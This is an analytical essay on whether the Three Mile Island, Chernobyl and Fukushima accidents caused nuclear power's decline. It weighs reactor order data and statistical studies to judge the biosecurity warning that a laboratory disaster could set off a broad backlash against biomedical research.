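# Nuclear power after its major accidents as a warning for biomedical research

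## The comparison and the background it needs

Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, but construction then slowed sharply in the United States and much of Europe. Many people blame three reactor accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Some specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse of dangerous organisms and of knowledge about them, see this history as a warning for the life sciences. They say a disaster that began in a laboratory might turn the public against far more than that laboratory.

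Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) write in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, a white paper from Texas A&M University, that a major accident or security breach would endanger public health and could also "erode public support for the life sciences." In their summary, they claim only that Three Mile Island greatly increased opposition to new nuclear plants. Later they write that Three Mile Island and Fukushima brought both public opposition and closer regulatory scrutiny, contributed to the decline in new reactors since the 1970s, and sped up the closing of plants after 2011. They add a medical case, the death of an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial in 1999, which they say frightened regulators and investors and slowed the field. They also fear that the United States could cede its lead in the life sciences to competitors,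 and they propose an independent federal agency for risky research.

### Earlier versions of the warning

The comparison is at least a decade old, but its parts appeared at different times. In December 2014, at a symposium summarized in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman named nuclear power as one field with useful experience of risks that are hard to quantify. Relman was discussing how to assess risk, and the summary records no prediction that support for biomedical research would collapse as it did for nuclear power.

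The fear of lost support appeared in an official document a few months later, but without the comparison to nuclear power. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. Its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) listed seven categories of risk for a contractor to study, and the last was loss of public confidence. The board warned that an accident with a modified pathogen could reduce public trust in science, with effects "felt widely across the scientific community."

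In *Biological research*, published that November, the biosafety specialist Tim Trevan (2015) urged laboratories to copy the safety culture of nuclear plants, airlines and the US Navy, partly to prevent "the shutdown of important research." The article presents the nuclear industry as a model of good practice, but takes its examples of public anxiety blocking science from biology: the limits that President George W. Bush placed on embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and the pause that influenza researchers adopted in 2012.

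A year later, the biodefense blog Pandora Report published *Sverdlovsk, Three Mile Island, and Government Oversight of Biological Safety* (2016), which compared the Three Mile Island accident with an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility that happened within a week of it. The leak killed between 60 and just over 100 people. The post mentions permanent damage to the nuclear industry's image, but draws the hopeful lesson that American regulators learned from their accident and plants became safer, while Soviet officials hid theirs.

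The explicit comparison was in print by 2021. Eban (2021), in *Viral Inflection*, a magazine investigation of the origin of COVID-19, quoted Jamie Metzl, a former National Security Council official who sat on a World Health Organization advisory committee. Metzl said a laboratory origin could "do to virology what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear science." Eban described the consequences as indefinite moratoriums and limits on funding. Metzl was explaining why Peter Daszak, a zoologist whose organization had passed US grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, moved so fast to organize a scientists' statement against the laboratory theory. He was not asking for more oversight in that passage. The origin of the pandemic remains in dispute, but whatever it was, the remark shows a problem with the warning, because scientists who expect an accident to ruin their field have a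 reason to deny one as well as to prevent one.

The argument also covers deliberate attacks. In an article excerpted by MIT News, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt predicted that a pandemic caused by a virus made from synthetic DNA would lead to "crippling restrictions on research."

### The argument in five steps

These writers share an argument about backlash that none of them sets out in full. Backlash here means that the public and political reaction to an accident restricts a whole field, including work that did not cause the accident. The steps of the argument need different kinds of evidence.

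1. **Major accidents slowed nuclear power.** The record of reactor orders, construction and cancellations bears on this, as do statistical studies that estimate what would have happened without the accidents. Dates matter a good deal. Snyder and colleagues speak of a decline since the 1970s, and Three Mile Island came only in March 1979, so the accident may have joined a decline that had already begun.

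2. **They did so through public fear, which acted on politics and regulation.** Surveys can show whether fear rose after each accident and whether it lasted. Studies of construction costs, and of the rules that regulators wrote afterwards, can help to separate the effect of fear from that of high interest rates or weak demand for electricity.

3. **A disaster traced to research would set off the same process.** Here the evidence has to come from biomedicine: how governments and publics reacted to past accidents, and how the United States has treated pathogen research since COVID-19. The differences between a power plant and a laboratory bear on it as well. CSIS's *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, from a Washington think tank, points to a large one, which is that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic and a reactor accident could not.

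4. **The restrictions would reach beneficial research.** The history of past restrictions can test this, and there is already some support for it. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. As Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* recounts, the pause also held up influenza projects that officials later judged to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to stop all laboratory work on seasonal flu.

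5. **Researchers therefore have a stake in stronger oversight beforehand.** This depends on whether oversight actually makes accidents rarer, and at what cost to research. The record of nuclear regulation is relevant, along with what does and doesn't carry over to laboratories.

Some steps in the argument matter more than others. If reactors stopped selling because they cost too much, and accidents had little to do with it, laboratories could still face a backlash, and the history of biomedicine might be enough to show that. But the nuclear case could no longer be used to estimate how large the backlash could be or how long it might last.

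A step is also missing before the conclusion. A laboratory that skimps on safety keeps the savings, but a backlash would hurt every laboratory in the field. So researchers can have a strong shared interest in safety but a weak individual one. This helps explain why Snyder and colleagues want a regulator with legal force instead of just appealing to scientists' good sense.

People who want less regulation also cite this nuclear history, but they blame the rules for the damage. They argue that after an accident, regulators demanded changes to plants that were already half built, and that the resulting delays were very expensive because the projects were financed with borrowed money. The lesson for biology would be that hasty rules after a scare can do more harm than the event that prompted them. Scientists raise a similar worry without referring to nuclear power. Several told Undark that shifting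 and poorly defined rules deter useful work and may do little for safety, and some of the researchers whom Snyder and colleagues consulted expected new oversight to slow them down. Both camps can accept that an accident leads to rules and that rules can shrink a field. They disagree about whether strict oversight before an accident prevents that harm or causes it sooner. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary that applies the history to artificial intelligence, includes warnings about both a disaster that destroys public trust and heavy-handed regulation based on speculative fears.

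### The three accidents

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but it still gave off heat. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Pandora Report stresses a maintenance lapse that had cut off a backup pump, but the presidential commission on the accident concluded that the lapse did not significantly affect the outcome. The building around the reactor held, and most of what escaped was chemically inert radioactive gas.

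At Chernobyl, operators were running a test at low power with safety systems switched off, and the reactor's design made it unstable under those conditions. Power surged, and explosions tore open the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building. A fire carried radioactive material across Europe for about ten days.

At Fukushima the reactors survived the earthquake, as far as most investigators can tell, and shut down as designed. The tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them.

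The ratings in the table come from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated 7.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | March 28, 1979 | April 26, 1986 | March 11, 2011 |
| Severity rating | 5 | 7 | 7 |
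| People who left | About 140,000, most by choice and for a short time | About 115,000 in 1986 and 220,000 later | More than 150,000 |
| Deaths counted | None | 30 workers and firefighters within months; 15 people from thyroid cancer by 2005 | One worker, from lung cancer; about 2,300 people from the hardships of evacuation and displacement |
| Cancer deaths projected | Fewer than one | 4,000 to 9,000 in United Nations estimates; far more in some others | Too few to detect, or about 130 |

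The death counts are fairly reliable, with a few complications. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and most of those who fled decided to on their own. Most studies have found no health effect from the radiation there, although the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues argued in 1997 that cancer had risen downwind. The Japanese government accepted the one lung cancer death from Fukushima as radiation-related in 2018, for purposes of compensation. The much larger figure is an official count for Fukushima prefecture, and it doesn't fully separate people who fled the radiation from people who lost their homes to the earthquake and tsunami.

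Most projections of deaths from nuclear accidents assume that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Across hundreds of millions of people, even a tiny risk can add up to thousands of deaths, which no survey could detect among the cancer deaths that would occur anyway. The total therefore depends heavily on which people are included. For Chernobyl, a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. The World Health Organization's figure of about 9,000 covers a wider population in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. In 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues put the total for Europe at about 16,000 by 2065, and Greenpeace published an estimate of about 93,000.

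The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation declines to make such projections for people who received low doses, because it considers the uncertainty too great. It expects no detectable rise in cancer from Fukushima. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University used the proportional assumption and estimated 130 deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

The accident that Snyder and colleagues say turned Americans against new plants, however, is the one with no counted deaths. If they are right, a laboratory accident might do political damage without killing many people.

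### Risky research and its share of biomedicine

People loosely use two overlapping terms for the research at issue. Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but its results or materials could also be used to cause serious harm. Taken literally, this definition covers most of biology, since knowledge of how a disease spreads can help a doctor or an attacker. The US government therefore uses a narrower term, "dual use research of concern," for the research with the greatest potential for misuse.

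Broadly, gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, such as engineering a bacterium to produce human insulin. Policy debates usually use the term much more narrowly. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), an ethical analysis written for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), limits it to work that aims, or is expected, to make pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. According to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), this usage became prominent after two groups published experiments on avian influenza in 2012. Supporters say such work helps health agencies judge which viruses might cause a pandemic and prepare vaccines. Critics doubt the benefits and fear that a pathogen could escape.

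Even the narrow sense of "gain-of-function" includes a lot of low-risk work. Relman complained at the 2014 symposium that the term didn't identify what worried people most, which Relman considered a "very small subset of experiments." US policy now has its own category, "dangerous gain-of-function research." An executive order of May 2025 and a policy of July 2026 define it and bar federal funding for it.

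There is no census of this small subset of research, and the available estimates count different things. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on NSABB, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most worrying work, a handful of them in the United States. Snyder and colleagues looked at research that could produce enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Funders referred only four such projects to the federal committee that reviews them between 2017 and 2024, which is almost certainly an undercount. In a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 53 of the 368 respondents at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might fit the description, though some of them worked at the same place and some may have misread the definition.

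Snyder and colleagues then assumed there would be 50 new projects a year, a deliberately high guess. That is less than 0.1 percent of the more than 58,000 awards NIH makes each year.

For the wider category of dual-use research of concern, one estimate comes from a machine-learning search of scientific papers from 2000 to 2022. Of 159,000 papers on pathogens, it found about 7,000, or 4.4 percent, that probably involved changing how dangerous a pathogen was. Some of those experiments made the pathogen weaker, so the true share of concern is lower, and research on pathogens is itself only a small part of biomedicine. The estimates are rough, but any of them would have to be enormously too low for the research it covers to make up a large share of the field.

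These proportions weaken the comparison with nuclear power. A reactor accident involves what the nuclear industry sells, but a laboratory disaster would probably come from a kind of work that most biologists never do. A cancer researcher could reasonably ask what it had to do with cancer research. The strong form of the warning holds only if the public or its representatives miss that distinction or write rules too broad to reflect it.

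Laboratories also differ in how they contain what they study, usually ranked on a scale of four biosafety levels (BSLs). A BSL-1 laboratory is an ordinary room with benches and a sink, suitable for harmless microbes. BSL-2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might create a spray. Eban compares BSL-2 security to that of an American dentist's office. BSL-3 is for organisms that may cause serious disease when inhaled, so air flows inward and workers pass through two sets of doors. BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents, and staff typically wear sealed, pressurized suits with their own air supply.

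A separate scale sorts organisms into four risk groups. Salmonella is in group 2, the plague bacterium and the original SARS virus are in group 3, and Ebola is in group 4. Work on a group 3 organism usually takes place at BSL-3, but the right precautions also depend on the experiment.

Few laboratories operate at the top two biosafety levels. Snyder and colleagues cite estimates of 148 BSL-3 and 11 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, compared with thousands or tens of thousands at BSL-2. But a high biosafety level does not reliably show that a laboratory does gain-of-function work. Many BSL-3 laboratories study or diagnose diseases such as tuberculosis without trying to make anything more dangerous, and a rule for all high-containment laboratories would apply to them too.

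## The record of reactors ordered, built and cancelled

To tell whether accidents slowed nuclear power, one has to know when the slowdown began, and that date depends on whether one counts orders, construction starts or grid connections. A utility usually orders a reactor before it has permission to build. Construction starts when workers pour the first concrete, and grid connection comes when the finished reactor first supplies electricity. Many years can separate these dates. *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, gives building times of 62 months for Zhangzhou 2 in China and 163 months for Rajasthan 7 in India, both of which joined the grid in 2025.

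Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee is an extreme American case of delay. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, ordered it in 1970, started construction in 1973 and connected it to the grid in 1996. The order dates from the nuclear boom, but the connection came 17 years after Three Mile Island, which makes the reactor look like part of a late revival. Its twin, Watts Bar 2, was not connected until 2016.

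Orders are the best guide to what utilities expected at the time, although an order is fairly cheap to cancel. Starting construction commits substantial money. Grid connections mostly reflect decisions made a decade or so earlier, so they are a poor guide to when utilities changed their minds.

The table adds up annual counts from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The EIA counts construction permits instead of first concrete pours, and full-power licenses instead of grid connections, but the dates are usually close enough for this purpose.

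| Period | Orders | Construction permits | Full-power licenses | Cancellations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 63 | 14 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 45 | 36 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 46 | 17 | 37 |
| 1979 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980–2003 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 65 |
| Total | 259 | 177 | 132 | 124 |

American reactor orders began to fall in 1974 and had almost stopped a year later. The number of permits issued fell later, from 13 in 1978 to two in 1979 and none after that. Someone who looked only at permits would think the industry stopped abruptly at the time of Three Mile Island. The number of operable reactors kept rising after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

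### The American decline before Three Mile Island

American orders peaked at 42 in 1973. They fell to 28 in 1974 and to four in 1975, and utilities ordered only nine more reactors before the accident in March 1979. Cancellations had begun too. Utilities eventually gave up 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered, and they had already dropped 53 of those by the end of 1978. (EIA's figures are annual, so they can't divide the six cancellations of 1979 into those before and after the accident.)

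In *Three Mile Island*, the energy researchers Hultman and Koomey (2013) use this record to argue against blaming the accident for the industry's decline. By their count, 40 percent of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, while EIA's numbers put the share at 43 percent. Koomey and Hultman (2011) had explained their reasons at more length in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, adding that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

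Their most convincing explanation is demand for electricity. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American consumption grew by around 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in a decade. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 it grew by about 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 23 years. Utilities had ordered plants expecting the faster growth to continue, and an industry spokesman of the time told a journalist that their projections "had to be tossed in the wastebasket." Utilities normally aimed to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand required, but the surplus reached 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and it stayed at 30 percent or more through 1984.

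The US Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. In 2016, about 500 would have supplied all the electricity Americans used on average.

High interest rates are a weaker explanation for the early decline. They matter a great deal to nuclear plants, which cost far more to build than to fuel. But Koomey and Hultman point out that American rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. Orders had been close to zero for years by then, so the peak can only help explain why utilities later abandoned plants they had already begun. Rates were also high in 1974, when banks charged their best customers as much as 12 percent, so borrowing costs may have contributed to the start of the decline.

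Cost overruns fit the timing better. Koomey and Hultman say that nuclear costs were rising fast well before the accident, partly because builders had rushed into larger designs before learning from smaller ones and had started building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. How much of the rise came from regulation is a separate dispute. They also mention a 1978 federal law that let independent companies compete to generate power, which gradually moved the risk of overruns from utility customers to investors.

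This evidence makes it very hard to claim that Three Mile Island started the American decline. Whether it deepened the decline is less clear, and the 40 percent figure is a bit misleading because most of the reactors cancelled early had no construction permit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* covers reactors whose owners had formally applied to build them. It lists 28 cancelled before 1979, of which only five had a construction permit, and another 61 cancelled from 1980 to 1995, of which more than half had one. Some of the later projects were far along. The owners of Zimmer 1 in Ohio abandoned the nearly finished reactor in 1984 and converted the plant to coal.

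Before the accident, utilities mostly cancelled reactors that were still being planned, while afterwards they mostly cancelled projects that already had a permit. This is what one would expect if the accident made reactors harder to finish, but a long slump in demand could produce the same pattern, since a company short of customers will drop its planned projects first and its half-built plants last. The other reactors cancelled after the accident were still waiting for a permit. So regulators had applications to consider after 1979 but issued no permits.

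Orders are also weak evidence because they were so low by 1978 that an accident could hardly reduce them, though it may have prevented a recovery. American orders had slumped once before, from 29 in 1967 to nine in 1969, and then climbed to the record of 1973. Koomey and Hultman doubt that they would have recovered again, given the surplus of power plants and the new competition. They conclude that the other causes together mattered more than the accident for new orders, but accept that it delayed some reactors under construction, raised their costs and did lasting harm to the industry's credibility. They also concede that no one will probably ever know exactly how much each cause contributed. I think their reading is about right, since the counts alone cannot be used to estimate what would have happened without the accident.

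### Construction starts around the world

The world total followed a similar course a little later. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives an average of about 19 construction starts a year from the mid-1960s through the early 1980s, and low single digits throughout the 1990s and early 2000s. Like American orders, world construction starts peaked before Three Mile Island, reaching more than 40 in 1976.

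Chernobyl accounts for only part of the drop in new reactors that followed it. Scientific American reports that about 20 new reactors a year came online in the 15 years before the accident, and that five years after it the average had dropped to four. Most reactors due to come online in 1991 would have had to start construction by about 1984, so many of the missing reactors had not been started when Chernobyl exploded. The accident did cause some of the gap, because the Soviet Union and Italy both abandoned reactors already under construction. Estimates of how many reactors Chernobyl prevented depend heavily on how they treat the decline that was already under way.

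Visualizing Energy attributes the long trough to Chernobyl and public concern about safety, along with rising costs, new regulatory obstacles, disputes over waste, and cheaper solar and wind power. Competition from solar and wind can't explain much about the 1990s, when solar power in particular was still very expensive.

The Fukushima accident in 2011 interrupted a recovery in reactor construction. Builders started 12 reactors in 2009 and 16 in 2010, most of them in China, but only four in 2011. Annual starts stayed between three and ten for the next dozen years, then reached 11 in both 2024 and 2025. According to the World Nuclear Association, only 2009 and 2010 had more starts in the past 40 years. Nuclear electricity output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012, but the association says it had already been slipping for five years, mainly because European reactors were producing less.

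### Countries that heard the same news

Italy reacted to Chernobyl more strongly than any other country with working reactors. In November 1987 Italians voted on three fairly technical questions about the siting of plants, payments to towns that hosted them, and the state utility's nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing plants. The government still took the large majorities as a rejection of nuclear power, abandoned two unfinished reactors at Montalto di Castro, and had closed the country's last plant by 1990. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to return to nuclear power.

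Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. Every option on the ballot led eventually to a phase-out of nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. But Sweden allowed utilities to finish the reactors they had under way, so the fleet grew from six reactors to 12 by 1985. Only two had closed by the deadline. Six still run. They supply about 29 percent of Sweden's electricity, according to *Nuclear power around the world*, published by the Spanish industry association Foro Nuclear.

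German utilities began their last three reactors in 1982, four years before Chernobyl, and finished them after it. In 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, changed course within days of Fukushima, and closed eight of the country's 17 reactors for good that summer. The last ones shut down in April 2023. Germany is probably the best example of a foreign accident hastening the end of a large, working nuclear industry, but the accident brought back a policy the country had already adopted.

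The French government, by contrast, launched a huge building program in 1974 in response to the first oil shock and continued it after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. France started building almost no reactors after 1991, by which time they supplied nearly three-quarters of its electricity and there was little need for more. This slowdown involved little backlash, but it lowers the world total just as Italy's does.

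Japan and South Korea import nearly all their fuel, and they kept building reactors too. Japan had 54 reactors by early 2011. South Korea had one at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and now has 26, which supply about 32 percent of its electricity, according to Foro Nuclear. Its president adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2017, and the next president dropped it in 2022.

The Soviet Union suspended or abandoned many reactors after Chernobyl, and the economic collapse of the 1990s held back much of the rest. Russia later resumed building at home and for foreign customers. The three surviving reactors at the Chernobyl plant went back into service, and the last ran until December 2000. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also restarted, in 1985, and ran until September 2019, according to Physics Today.

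China connected its first power reactor in December 1991, so it had no nuclear power industry for the first two accidents to harm. After Fukushima, it stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half, then built more than any other country.

These countries differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. The ones that kept building tended to have state-backed utilities, fast-growing demand or little fuel of their own. Soviet and Chinese citizens also had few ways to stop a project, while Italians and Swedes could vote on nuclear power. Exposure to fallout doesn't explain the pattern well, since Chernobyl's cloud crossed France too. Still, the differences are large enough to show that a major accident doesn't by itself end reactor construction. A government or an electorate had to decide to stop, and many chose not to.

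### Japan after 2011

Japan after Fukushima is the clearest case of an accident directly changing a nuclear program. Before the accident, reactors supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Utilities shut down the reactors at other plants in stages for routine inspections and then could not get permission or local consent to restart them, so by May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer, but Japan again had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

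A new regulator took over in Japan in September 2012 and the next year issued stricter standards that every reactor had to meet before it could restart. The upgrades were not worth the money for some older plants. Japan has permanently closed 21 of its 54 reactors, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi, leaving 33. Green (2026) reports in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* that 18 of those were still in long-term outage on July 1, 2026, so 15 had restarted.

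The latest reactor to restart, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. It passed its main safety review in 2017, but security lapses and the need for the local governor's consent kept it shut until January 2026. Nuclear power supplied a little over 9 percent of Japan's electricity in the year to March 2025. The government wants about 20 percent by 2040, which would still be less than before the accident.

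The restarts show that Japan never adopted a lasting phase-out like Germany's. Even so, 15 years later more than half of its surviving reactors were idle, though the tsunami had damaged very few of them. If a laboratory disaster led to a similar process, requiring each laboratory to prove its safety again under new rules might stop a lot of research for a long time, even if governments banned none of it.

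### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Counts of the world's reactors differ, mainly because they treat idle reactors differently. Green, a longtime critic of the industry, takes his figures from the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an independent annual survey. The *Status Report* counted 411 operating reactors in 31 countries in July 2026, down from a peak of 438 in 2002, and classed another 30 as being in long-term outage. JAIF (2026), the Japanese industry association, lists 434 operating reactors and 86 under construction.

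BigGo Finance's *AI Power Demand Revives Nuclear* (2026) gives a lower figure of 79 reactors under construction in early November and calls it the highest since the year of the Chernobyl accident. It attributes the growth to data centers' demand for electricity and to unreliable supplies of fossil fuel. China is building 38 of the 79, India eight and Russia seven. The World Nuclear Association counts 11 construction starts in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts only one in Russia. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) finds that 94 percent of the reactors begun in the past decade had a Chinese or Russian design. Russia's customers include Egypt, Türkiye and Bangladesh, none of which had nuclear power before.

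Nuclear power can reasonably be described as stagnant worldwide. Reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2025, but according to Green this was only 40 terawatt-hours, or about 1.5 percent, more than the previous record, set in 2006. Their share of the world's electricity has fallen from 17.5 percent in 1996 to just under 9 percent because other sources grew much faster.

The flat total combines two opposite trends, though. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* estimates that over 20 years China gained about 50 reactors while the rest of the world lost about 50. Outside China, nuclear output was 14 percent lower in 2025 than in 2006. "Stagnation" therefore describes few individual countries well. Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power and the American fleet slowly shrank, while China, India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates expanded. Even China relies on nuclear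 power far less than France does. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026) reports that China's 64 reactors supply only 5 percent of its electricity.

In the West, the revival so far consists mostly of policy. BigGo Finance reports that Italy, Sweden and Belgium have scrapped their phase-outs and that the United States is pursuing an $80 billion expansion. Nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026) reports that Taiwan, which closed its last reactor in 2025, has already taken steps that could reverse the decision. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, but three of its reactors closed that year.

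More than 20 countries pledged in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 have now signed, but construction has been slower to follow. The World Nuclear Association calculates that to meet that goal, builders would have to start about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s. The economist John Quiggin is much more skeptical. His paper *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (2026) found only one final investment decision in the three countries that led the pledge, the United States, Britain and France. It was for two reactors at Sizewell C in England.

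Many hopes rest on small modular reactors, which companies would build largely in factories to a standard design. Gerrard (2026) notes in *Mapped* that no new land-based plant of this kind is in commercial use in the Western world. But World Nuclear News reported that American regulators issued a construction permit for one at Clinch River, Tennessee, in September 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of cancelled reactors includes an earlier project at Clinch River, which ended in 1983.

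The last American nuclear revival is a reason for caution. In the late 2000s utilities planned as many as 30 reactors, and the NRC lists 16 that they cancelled between 2010 and 2019. Fukushima may have played some part, but two of the cancellations came before it, and cheap natural gas undercut nuclear power in the same years. In 2021 forecasters expected the American fleet to keep shrinking, and Physics Today lists low gas prices and weak growth in demand among the reasons. Two large reactors from the revival, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, reached the grid in 2023 and 2024. Georgia Power had cancelled an earlier pair with the same names in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island.

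## Statistical studies of how accidents changed building and health

Counts of reactors show when nuclear power slowed down, but not how much of the slowdown an accident caused. For that, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the accident. They often look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Chernobyl looks like a good one for studying Western nuclear power because it resulted from a Soviet design and Soviet operators' mistakes, not from American or French demand for electricity.

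The best natural experiments leave some people unaffected. If one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbor does not, economists can use employment in the neighboring state to estimate what would have happened without the raise. Chernobyl left no such comparison group, since every country with reactors heard about it within days. Researchers therefore have to infer what would have happened without the accident largely from earlier trends, and their estimates depend heavily on how they do this. Suppose a country added ten reactors a year before an accident and two a year afterwards. The accident reduced additions by eight a year if the country would otherwise have kept adding ten, but by only one if a slump in orders would have cut the number to three anyway.

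### An estimate of 389 missing reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure Chernobyl's effect in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a paper they still label preliminary. They used International Atomic Energy Agency records to calculate the yearly change in the number of operating reactors over 64 years in each of the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. The world total rose steeply to 363 reactors in 1985 and much more slowly afterwards.

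Their regression compares each country's average yearly gain in reactors before and after the accident. The gain was 0.301 reactors per country lower afterwards, or about ten fewer reactors a year across all 34 countries. They multiply this by 38 years to get 389 missing reactors, nearly as many as operate worldwide today.

They then divided the countries by their 1985 scores on a standard democracy index. The 15 democracies had 294 of the 363 reactors. The table shows how much yearly growth fell per country under different statistical controls. Makarin and colleagues give only the total of 389; the other totals come from applying the same multiplication to their other results.

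| What the regression controls for | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries | Missing reactors implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed differences between countries | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 | 389 |
| The same, plus income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 882 |
| The same as the first row, plus a separate trend for each country | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 | 787 |

Makarin and colleagues cautiously chose the smallest total, but changing the controls more than doubles the estimate. Even the smallest total is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 70 to 710 reactors.

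They argue that democracies account for most of the decline because voters and lobbies there have more say over new plants. The figures fit that argument, but they also fit other explanations. The democracies of 1985 were mostly rich countries where demand for electricity had slowed, and France already had most of the reactors it needed. Sorting countries by their politics in 1985 also puts South Korea among the non-democracies, although it has elected its presidents freely since 1987 and built most of its reactors after that.

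Aleh Cherp and coauthors offer a rival explanation based on when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. According to a summary by IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University in Sweden, nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing demand had adopted nuclear power by the end of the 1980s. The exceptions, such as Australia and Saudi Arabia, had huge supplies of fossil fuel. By the 1990s the industry had no large, rich, growing markets left to enter. This can explain why few new countries adopted nuclear power, but it explains less about why countries that already had reactors stopped building more.

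### Orders, construction starts and operating reactors

Makarin and colleagues reach 389 by assuming that the growth of the years before 1986 would have continued for another four decades. The American record makes this very hard to believe. They attribute 173 of the missing reactors to the United States, but American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. Utilities canceled 65 reactors between 1980 and 2003, many of them before Chernobyl. Even if the accident had caused all 65 cancellations, nobody had ordered the other 100 or more missing reactors.

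American regulators issued their last nuclear construction permits of the twentieth century seven years before the Chernobyl accident. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on an economics blog, nevertheless repeats the claim that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

The sharp break in 1986 partly reflects the peak in construction starts a decade earlier. Those reactors reached the grid by the mid-1980s, and fewer would have followed even without the Chernobyl accident. Oil prices also collapsed around the time of the accident, which made fossil fuels more attractive. The regression compares only the periods before and after Chernobyl, so it attributes to the accident everything that later reduced the number of reactors, including the closures in Germany and Japan after Fukushima.

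An accident can reduce the number of reactors opening almost immediately if it delays projects already under way. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), Makarin and colleagues attributed the drop in reactor openings to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays plausibly explain part of the drop, but a delayed reactor will still open unless its owner abandons the project.

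Construction starts are a better measure because they respond sooner. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), the energy economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei used them to study 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Csereklyei added up the capacity of the reactors that each country began each year, then used regressions to estimate how that capacity changed after three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 meltdown at Lucens, a small experimental reactor in Switzerland. The regressions controlled for how much energy the country had used and how much capacity it had started building the year before.

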